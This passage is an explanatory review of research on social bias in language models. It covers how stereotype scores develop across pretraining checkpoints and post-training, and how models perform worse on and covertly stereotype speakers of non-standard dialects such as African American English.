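A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to see when an association appears and whether later stages weaken it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hope that such work will let developers predict a model's biases from early signals and intervene before training ends. Few developers release checkpoints from pretraining, so most studies use the Allen Institute's OLMo models or Pythia, an older family from the research group EleutherAI.

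### Tests that compare two sentences

An early checkpoint cannot answer questions, but it assigns a probability to any sentence, which is all that two widely used bias tests need. CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ in the group they describe, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". StereoSet typically keeps the group and changes the description. One item describes girls as tending to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The first word is the stereotype, the second is its opposite, and the third is used to check whether the model assigns higher probability to sentences that make sense.

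The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the higher probability, adjusted for length:

score = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ ln P(s_i) / b(s_i) > ln P(a_i) / b(a_i) ]

Here s_i is the stereotyped sentence in pair i, a_i is its opposite, b is a sentence's length in bytes (about one per letter), and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by length can change which sentence scores higher. The sentence about old people has 33 bytes and the one about young people has 35. If their log probabilities are −26.4 and −27.3, the first is more likely, but the second has the higher value per byte (−0.78 against −0.80), so the pair counts against the stereotype.

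Before any training, OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs and only 21% on the pairs about religion, although researchers usually treat 50% as unbiased. With random parameters, every token has roughly the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens per byte scores higher. If "Muslim" and "Christian" are one token each, the sentence with the longer word scores higher, whatever it says about the group. After pretraining, the religion score was 43%, one of the largest increases of any category, even though 43% on its own looks like a mild preference against stereotypes.

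The items are also poor. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports considerable noise in both datasets. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that 80% of its sampled items passed a check by crowdworkers, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. The stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs are mostly American, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* adds that short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context. Some categories are also small. Only 72 of the 1,677 pairs in the revised English version of CrowS-Pairs are about physical appearance, so that category's score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

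### A rapid rise early in pretraining

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues ran both tests on more than 780 checkpoints, including some from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how the 1-billion-parameter model changed during training. The last column gives the typical probability of the right word on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. Mid-training is a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training.

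| OLMo 2 1B checkpoint | CrowS-Pairs score | Probability of the right last word |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 0% |
| Step 10,000 (21 billion tokens) | 54.9% | 7% |
| Step 130,000 (about 270 billion) | 58.1% | 15% |
| End of pretraining (4 trillion) | 59.7% | 21% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 18% |
| After training on example answers | 59.1% | 18% |
| After preference training | 59.9% | 16% |
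| Final Instruct model | 59.7% | 16% |

Yahia and colleagues define the acquisition of bias as the period when the score rises most sharply, and place it in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. About two thirds of the total rise had taken place by step 10,000, and 88% by step 130,000.

The percentage depends on how long the run is. For OLMo 2 1B, 6.8% is about 270 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 300 billion in the entire pretraining of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In Pythia 1B, the score had also made roughly two thirds of its rise by about 21 billion tokens, which was already 7% of the run. The number of tokens therefore seems a better guide than the share of training, although each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

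Yahia and colleagues argue that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. Across checkpoints, the bias score correlates strongly with LAMBADA performance, at 0.89 to 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate.

Their comparison with the corpus is more informative. For each pair, they counted how often the key words occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own pretraining text, and calculated

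Δ = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, opposite word)

A positive Δ means that the corpus links the group more closely to the stereotype. They checked whether models showed a stronger stereotypical preference on pairs with a higher Δ, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no relationship in untrained models. From step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo it remained fairly stable through post-training. At step 2,000, OLMo still gave the right last word in LAMBADA a probability of only about 0.1%, so associations from the corpus were detectable before the model could predict text well. This is a correlation, and Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun swaps are better evidence of cause.

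In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked Pythia 6.9B for the gender of people in short sentences, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as options. When the sentence made the gender clear, the model did about equally well for men and women until around step 80,000 of 143,000. After that, it became more accurate and more confident for men. Stopping at step 80,000 would have reduced the gender gap on the researchers' measure from 0.73 to 0.05, but lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.7%. A score based only on which answer was more likely barely showed the change. Associations may therefore form early in training, while a gap in performance opens much later.

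### Random seeds and data recipes

Models trained on the same text can differ because a random seed determines their initial parameters and the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Yahia and colleagues tested the ten models with 410 million parameters. The models' final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

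Scores for single categories varied much more. The score for physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, a difference of 14 pairs out of 72. The ten models averaged 51% on CrowS-Pairs, close to the 50% that would indicate no bias, but this average combined 72% for disability with 38% for religion. A developer could not solve the problem by choosing the best seed, because the seed closest to 50% on one test was not the closest on the other.

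To study the effect of the training text, Yahia and colleagues used 25 models from DataDecide, a project that trained models of the same design on different data recipes. Each model had a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, about twice the range across seeds. StereoSet scores ranged from 59.4% to 63.7%.

Few changes had a consistent effect. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents according to one quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for the web corpus Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline. A mix of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma gave a higher StereoSet score than either corpus alone. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a recipe depends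 on the corpus and the type of bias. But they compared only one training run per recipe, so many of the one- or two-point differences could be due to chance.

Filtering for educational text produced a larger change in their results, one that is harder to dismiss. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs. Training on only the top 10% of that corpus, as ranked by FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier, lowered the score to 55.4%, and training on the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%, the lowest of all 25. The StereoSet score fell by only about two points. FineWeb-Edu contains almost no African American English, so a filter that lowers a stereotype score may also remove a group's own writing.

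### Exchanging activations between base and tuned models

The table above shows the same overall score before and after post-training, but two models could reach the same score in different ways. Yahia and colleagues therefore used causal tracing on pairs of base and tuned models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They corrupted the word for the group in StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession, then restored single activations. The restored activation came from the same model in some runs and from its base or tuned counterpart in others.

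It made almost no difference which model supplied the activation. At the group word in the first layer, the share of the preference recovered differed by at most 0.024. The stereotypical preferences changed modestly in strength. For professions, they rose by 14% in OLMo and 10% in Qwen but fell by 9% in Llama. For race, they fell by 2–4% in all three, though none of the declines was statistically significant.

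These results are not very surprising, because the base and tuned models had almost the same parameters. The typical cosine similarity between matching parts was 0.987 to 0.9999, so nearly any activation would probably work in both models. Restoring the group word in the first layer is also nearly the same as putting the word back into the sentence. The exchange makes it unlikely that post-training rebuilt the model's representations of these groups, but it is weak evidence about how the tuned model uses them when it answers a request.

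*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 3. The distribution of bias-related neurons over the layers barely changed across eight post-training checkpoints, apart from a slight shift away from layer 31. This does not show that the neurons' effect on the output also stayed the same.

### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own example answers and on the other's. They repeated this with three seeds, which gave 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each.

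Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, which suggests that the biases came more from the base model than from tuning. On average, sharing a base made bias scores about 11% closer together, while sharing tuning data made them only about 4% closer. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

Pretraining thus mattered more than tuning data in this comparison, although the models grouped only loosely by either one. Some biases were weak in the base models before tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, where 0 means no bias. The developers' own tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Tuning had brought out strong biases in opposite directions, and after the swap most models kept the direction associated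 with their base. Itzhak and colleagues tuned a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may have restricted what tuning could change. Their two base models also differ in architecture, not just training text.

### Larger changes in generated stories

Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write stories about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose with each stage of post-training. They were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Differences between occupations remained large. The odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

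The first increase is the least certain because the base model and the tuned versions received different kinds of prompts, as in Thaler and colleagues' study. The three tuned versions received the same prompt, but the differences between them are small compared with their margins of error.

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training also made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and not statistically significant after the later ones. The base model's stories had been slightly more varied for women, so post-training reversed the difference, a change that a test comparing two fixed sentences cannot detect.

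### How both results can hold

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that sampling the next word many times would eventually give the same numbers as reading its probability directly. The results of tests that read probabilities and tests that generate text conflict mainly because the tests use different questions.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a worker is a woman are

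P(woman | job) / P(man | job) = [P(job | woman) / P(job | man)] × [P(woman) / P(man)]

The first factor on the right is the association between the job and gender, and the second is how often the model writes about women in general. Suppose post-training multiplies the second factor by 3.14 and leaves the first unchanged. A job with equal numbers of women and men would become 76% female, while one that was 2% female would reach only 6%. The stories would change a great deal, but the order of the jobs by their share of women would stay the same, much as Gadhia and colleagues found.

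StereoSet would miss most of this shift. When both sentences begin with the same group, the probability of naming that group largely cancels out, and the test compares only the descriptions that follow. CrowS-Pairs changes the group between sentences, so it should pick up some of the shift. OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs gender score rose by 3.4 points during post-training. The formula is an idealisation, because a model's answers to separate prompts may not give consistent probabilities.

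*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly reports that instruction tuning generally raised the level of expertise in models' output but mostly preserved the ranking of demographic groups. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some conflicting findings to researchers using one measure before a model's adaptation and another afterwards. It measures the size of the bias separately from whether the bias for each occupation keeps the same direction.

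Context probably matters too, because the paired tests score bare sentences, which resemble pretraining text, while post-training teaches a model how to respond to requests. Lum and colleagues tested seven tuned models on short gender tests and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. The short tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased on the realistic tasks. Results on the three tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other.

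Paired sentences therefore suit questions about when a base model learns an association and which text it came from. Testing the finished model on the task people will use it for is a better way to find out what they will receive. Nobody has run both kinds of test on the same series of checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues tried to add BBQ, a question-answering test with 58,492 items, but the early models often gave invalid answers or favoured particular answer letters, which can push the bias score towards zero.

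### Whether debiasing has to happen in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that ordinary post-training leaves most of these associations in place. Associations learned early are not necessarily permanent. None of the post-training they studied was designed to lower the scores, and they did not test a debiasing method at any stage.

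Later training aimed directly at stereotypes can change bias scores. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that preference training of Llama 3 8B kept lowering the model's StereoSet score as it continued. The score could reach 50%, but without careful control it fell below 50% and the bias reversed. Given Lum and colleagues' results, a score of 50% would not guarantee fairer stories.

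The conclusion is better supported for covert bias. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B and found them inadequate for reducing covert bias against African Americans. Training the model on example answers before preference training made the biases harder to shift. Other methods might still work.

Reducing bias by changing pretraining is also difficult. All 25 data recipes scored above 50% on both tests, although their designers were not trying to reduce bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes trying out methods on small models to save compute. Of the methods it tested within the model, adding a penalty for bias to the training loss reduced bias the most, but also lowered accuracy the most.

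It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the most capable models. Yahia and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, exchanged activations only in models of 1 to 1.5 billion, and used only English stereotypes. Size may matter, since Patel and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B assigned a gender more often than a much smaller Pythia model when the text gave none. Paired-sentence tests are hard to run on commercial systems. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audits on ten frontier models but excludes CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet because they need more access than the developers' public interfaces provide.

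## How models process and judge non-standard dialects

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure what a model associates with groups named in a sentence. Chatbot users seldom state their race or region, but their grammar and spelling often give clues to both. Because of their dialect, a model can perform worse for them (a performance gap) and can also associate them with more negative traits (covert bias).

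A dialect counts as non-standard because schools and governments favour another variety, not because it lacks rules. In African American English, for example, an unchanging "be" marks a habit, so "she be working" means she usually works.

### The same question in two dialects

Yang compared how models handle African American English and Standard American English at each stage from the tokenizer to post-training, using texts that exist in both dialects. Some are tweets that people rewrote in Standard American English, and others are passages that a program converted into five dialects by applying grammar rules. A third collection, ReDial, has 1,200 questions on mathematics, programming, logic and planning.

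Models might answer the two versions of a text differently because the versions differ in meaning. Yang checked for this with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between the two versions was above 0.98 for the program's conversions and 0.92 for the tweets, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts. Translations of the tweets into other languages scored between 0.53 and 0.87. The pairs therefore mean much the same, at least as measured by one small model. But the check covered only the tweets and the converted passages, not ReDial, which the accuracy results come from.

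The table shows the accuracy of six of the eight models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |

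All eight models did worse overall in African American English than in Standard American English, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The smallest differences could be due to chance, and on some tasks scores were higher in African American English. Qwen 3 8B, for example, solved 74.7% of the planning questions in African American English and 68.9% in Standard American English.

GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, or about a third more wrong answers. Reasoning raised its accuracy by about 28 points in both dialects but narrowed the gap between them only from 3.7 points to 3.1.

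Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to explain the loss of accuracy. When Yang deleted or replaced characters in the standard questions, or translated the questions into other languages, the accuracy of nine smaller models fell by at most 1.2 points. Rewriting the questions in African American English lowered it by 3.1 points. Rewriting a question may make it more ambiguous in a way that random typing errors do not, so some of the difference could still come from the questions themselves.

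Grammar may affect models' accuracy on non-standard dialects more than spelling does. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan and Choi (2025) found that three features accounted for most of the accuracy loss in several dialects: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a shop on the corner"), "y'all", and the omission of "is" or "are". Deas and colleagues had found that C4's block list made this omission much rarer in African American English text, so filtering may have removed examples of a construction that models handle badly.

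### Whether the tokenizer is responsible

Yang compared seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. On the tweets, African American English needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word, or about 70 more per 1,000 words. That makes it slightly more expensive to use services that charge by the token.

Among the other dialects, Appalachian and Chicano English needed more tokens than Standard American English, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Yang notes that the ranking by token count loosely follows speakers' incomes, but six varieties and rough income estimates are too little evidence to establish a link.

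To test whether the tokenizer causes the accuracy gap, Yang gave nine models the ReDial questions one character at a time. "Building" and "buildin'" then both break into single characters, so the standard spelling loses the advantage of having its own token. If tokenization caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

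This makes it unlikely that splitting the question into fragments is the main problem when a model reads it. The test cannot rule out an effect of the tokenizer, however, because the models were trained on text in ordinary tokens, and splitting dialect words into fragments may have made the dialect harder to learn during training.

### Activations and training gradients

In all nine models, a probe could tell the two dialects apart with at least 99% accuracy from the activations at the point where the model gave its answer. When the models read single characters, the probe's accuracy was still between 86.4% and 99.6%. As with other probes, this does not show that the dialect information affects the answer.

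Similar activations do not guarantee similar answers. In the last layer, activations for dialect text were closer to those for Standard American English than activations for almost any of the damaged or translated texts were. But African American English reduced accuracy the most.

Yang also examined what the models would learn from each dialect. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of texts A and B, a small training step of size η on text A changes the loss on text B by about

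ΔL_B ≈ −η g_A · g_B

The more similar two texts' gradients are, the more training a model on one helps it predict the other. In nine base models, the gradients for the Standard American English and African American English versions of the same ReDial question had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated questions in Standard American English. If all the gradients had the same length, a training step on a standard question would help the model with that question's African American English version only about 60% as much as with an unrelated standard question.

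Yang concludes that dialect content is harder for models to learn from. A simpler explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to predict wording as well as content, and two questions in the same dialect tend to be worded alike. Deleting 15% of a question's characters lowered the similarity to 0.36, almost as much as changing the dialect. The result still matters for the make-up of a corpus, because if training on Standard American English helps less with African American English than with Standard American English, the model depends more on African American English text, which is scarce in training corpora.

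All nine base models also had a higher loss on the African American English questions, by an average of 0.56 per token, which means the typical probability they gave to the correct next token was about 43% lower. This result directly measures the difference between two groups' losses, the L_g in the earlier formula. Some of this difference might remain even in a perfect model, because a dialect without a fixed spelling is less predictable.

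### Reward models and replies

Many developers use a reward model in post-training. The reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, and the assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives low scores to answers in a dialect, the assistant can learn to avoid that dialect.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American English and mainstream English. On the African American English texts, the models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on average. They also often gave these texts lower scores.

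Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a ReDial question in Standard American English and once after its African American English version. Five models gave significantly higher scores after the Standard American English version, three gave significantly higher scores after the African American English version, and two showed no significant difference. On average, scores were higher with Standard American English for programming and with African American English for logic and planning, but all of these effects were small.

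The two studies measured different things. Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Post-training usually compares several answers to one question, so a reward model that lowered the score of every answer to a dialect question by the same amount would not favour any of them. Low scores for text in the dialect are a more direct concern, because they could train the assistant to avoid writing in it.

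Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than tokens found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". Neither is a sensible answer, so this result is weak evidence of how the reward models treat real writing.

Assistants that have finished training tend to favour the standard variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred Standard American English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. A model that fully used its context would expect the same writer to continue in the same dialect. All six models had been through both pretraining and post-training, so either could be the cause. Not every speaker would want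 a chatbot to imitate the dialect, but a model makes an error when it changes the dialect of a story or message it is helping someone write.

Yang argues that the disadvantage accumulates at every stage. The experiments found differences at every stage, but Yang did not train any models and acknowledges that the study cannot identify when the disparities arise. The study also cannot show how much each stage adds to the final gap in accuracy.

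### Matched guise probing

A model may associate traits with the person asking, which accuracy tests do not measure. Sociolinguists have studied such associations in people since the 1960s with the matched guise technique. Participants hear recordings of the same message in different languages or dialects and rate the speaker's traits, such as intelligence. Because the message is the same, differences in the ratings come from the way of speaking.

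Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models and called it matched guise probing. Despite the name, it measures output probabilities and does not train a probe on activations. One tweet in the study begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". The researchers placed each version in a prompt that never mentions race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.

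For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ln [ P(x | v(a_i)) / P(x | v(s_i)) ]

where a_i is the African American English text in pair i, s_i is its standard version, and v is the prompt around it. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.6% after the first and 0.4% after the second. That pair contributes ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English, and a negative one means that it associates the adjective more with Standard American English.

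Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets, each paired with a standard-dialect version, and 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. The paired tweets isolate the effect of dialect. The unpaired tweets are more realistic, because people who speak different dialects tend to write about different things. Both sets gave similar results overall.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five models are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The researchers took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans chose the adjectives they thought best described various ethnic groups.

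The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three were among the top five that study participants chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The participants' lists also had some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", but the models' lists had none.

Hofmann and colleagues describe these stereotypes as more negative than any about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment with people. But the participants in those experiments described an ethnic group, while the models described the writer of a particular tweet, and people may judge a dialect more harshly than the group that speaks it. A fairer comparison would give people the same tweets and adjectives.

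The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4–5% less likely after a text in African American English. Professor, psychologist and economist were among the jobs least associated with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most. Across occupations, association scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

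In a third experiment, a tweet served as the only statement by a defendant in a hypothetical trial. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants whose statement was in African American English and 62.1% of those whose statement was in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with Standard American English.

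Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a bias against errors nor a bias against dialects in general was enough to explain the stereotypes. They tested these explanations with noisy text and with other dialects, including Appalachian English. Each of eight features of African American English, such as habitual "be" and "finna" (about to), also triggered the stereotypes by itself. Texts with more of these features had a stronger effect.

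### Overt and covert stereotypes

The models gave very different results when the prompt called people "Black" or "White". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then associated African Americans only with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", although both models' top adjectives for speakers of the dialect were all negative.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, to see what that training had changed. They rated the top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

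| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (prompt names the race) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (prompt contains the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the covert ones did not change significantly, and the gap between them grew from 1.37 to 2.08. The researchers conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. Their data do not show that it makes covert bias worse, although they suggest this in their discussion. They also compared only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. Barnhart and colleagues' later experiments with preference training support the main conclusion.

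Larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones but showed stronger covert stereotypes. A developer could therefore close the performance gap and leave the covert bias unchanged or even increase it.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove overt racism through filtering and human feedback because they know to look for it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach models to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. They also point out that the web contains parodies of African American English, and Deas and colleagues' annotators had already found exaggerated imitations in C4. A model could learn the dialect partly from people mocking it, although neither study tested this by training a model without the parodies.

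### Naming the dialect and comparing two writers

Later studies found covert bias in newer models and in another language, but they make it less clear that the bias stays hidden when the group is named. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Alemannic. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect.

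Each prompt presented two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect. Some prompts included a passage by each writer, while others only named the variety each writer used. The model then assigned adjectives to the two writers. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite stereotype, minus 1. If four out of five fit for each writer, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no consistent association.

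Every model showed significant bias, both when the prompt named the dialect and when it included a passage written in it. In surveys, Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models associated them with unfriendly adjectives. Every model also showed bias when making decisions about the writers, such as which of them should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing a passage in it. Bui and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that explicitly mentioning a group produces little bias.

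Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether it matters that a model sees two people at once. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini to rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the two versions either separately or together. To measure the gap, the researchers used Cohen's d:

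d = mean(r_s − r_a) / standard deviation of (r_s − r_a)

where r_s is the rating of the standard tweet and r_a the rating of the African American English one. If the standard tweets score 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.6, a medium effect.

Even when rating each tweet separately, all three models gave the African American English versions lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. The effect size (d) for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. The increase was not universal, since other versions of Llama showed weaker covert bias than Llama 3.1 8B in the side-by-side test. Where the gaps do grow, testing a model on one person at a time will underestimate its bias in hiring and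 other tasks that require ranking people.

Stating the dialect of each tweet had mixed effects. It increased the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini in side-by-side ratings, but reduced bias for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 when tweets were rated separately. Bui and colleagues always presented two writers together, and their findings agree with the side-by-side results.

Kondapally and colleagues present their result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, but the label in the 2024 study named a race, while the labels in the two later studies named a way of speaking. Developers train models to avoid negative statements about Black people, and that training may not extend to statements about a dialect. All three sets of results could therefore be right. The simplest test would be to use the race label, the dialect label and the dialect itself on the same models and the same traits.

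### Race, prestige and housing

African American English and Standard American English differ both in prestige and in the race people associate with them, so comparing how a model treats them cannot separate the effects of race and prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji added two Nigerian varieties to the comparison in a paper at AIES 2026, a conference on AI and ethics. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin both have mainly Black speakers, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige, so race alone cannot explain any difference in how a model treats them.

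According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They gave the sentences to ten open-weight models and collected more than half a million scores for adjectives such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable". The prompts presented the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer.

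The models associated the varieties with different stereotypes. In an interview in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah tells Smith (2026) that they chose to study housing partly because researchers had already documented the same discrimination by people. In telephone studies in the United States, landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings, often before asking about their income.

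Models that process speech can show a similar bias. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

### Whether the texts represent real speakers

Two versions of a text can mean the same thing but differ in length, formality and spelling as well as dialect. Dalhousie News quotes Orji as saying that any difference in the models' responses must come from the dialect because the versions mean the same thing, but that is too strong for most paired texts. In the example about bad dreams, the original tweet has "cus" where the standard version has "because", and many people who do not speak African American English also write "cus". Hofmann and colleagues' tests of noisy text and single features make it unlikely that informality explains the whole difference, but it may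 explain part of it.

The evidence on African American English also depends heavily on one dataset. Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues and Yang all used the same collection of paired tweets, so their results do not come from independent samples of the dialect. The dataset's creators selected the tweets with an automatic classifier and paid crowdworkers to write the standard versions. Deas and colleagues found that a classifier of this kind often mislabelled web pages. The classifier probably works better on tweets, since it was built from them, but it will favour tweets with many obvious features of the dialect. Models may react less strongly to someone who uses only a few of these features.

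Hofmann and colleagues defend tweets as a rich source of dialect, in which people often spell words the way they say them. Some employers' systems already analyse applicants' social media posts, so tweets are a realistic input for that use. They represent cover letters and court statements less well, because many speakers would switch to a more standard style in those settings.

Synthetic text raises a different concern, because a program that applies grammar rules can use a feature too often, or in combinations that no speaker would produce. A model might then respond to the oddness rather than the dialect. This concern applies to the converted passages in Yang's study and the machine-translated part of the texts used by Mire and colleagues. Yang recommends collecting parallel texts from native speakers instead. In the German study, the dialect passages are real Wikipedia articles, although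 an encyclopedia article is an unusual example of how Bavarian speakers write. GPT-4o produced the standard versions, which a native speaker then corrected.

### From word probabilities to decisions

Conviction rates above 60% have no meaning by themselves here, because no court would convict someone on the basis of a tweet about bad dreams. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out all other evidence because it would have made the effect of dialect harder to isolate. The 6.6-point difference is therefore good evidence that dialect can influence a verdict, but a poor estimate of how often it would. Strong evidence of guilt or innocence would probably reduce the effect of dialect.

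A difference in word probabilities also may not affect anyone. Abdullah told Smith that the bias lies in these probabilities rather than in the final text, so ordinary tests of a model's output will miss it. But a bias that never reaches the output will leave many users unaffected. If the probability of "lazy" rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, a chatbot that always writes the most likely word will give the same answer. The rise matters more if a program ranks applicants by such probabilities, or if two options are nearly tied.

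The later studies show that dialect bias affects models' output. Kondapally and colleagues measured models' ratings, and Bui and colleagues measured models' recommendations. But both studies asked for judgements that a well-designed system might never request, such as how intelligent a tweet is or which of two people should work on a farm. Lum and colleagues found that short tests for gender bias were a poor guide to realistic tasks, which is a reason for caution about these dialect results.

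None of these dialect studies tested a system that employers or landlords use. A more convincing test would submit complete applications, including references, income and work history, that differ only in dialect, and compare who gets an interview or a viewing. Native speakers would need to write both versions, and the test would need to include several applicants at a time, since the bias can grow when a model compares people directly.

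## Whose language and opinions models match best

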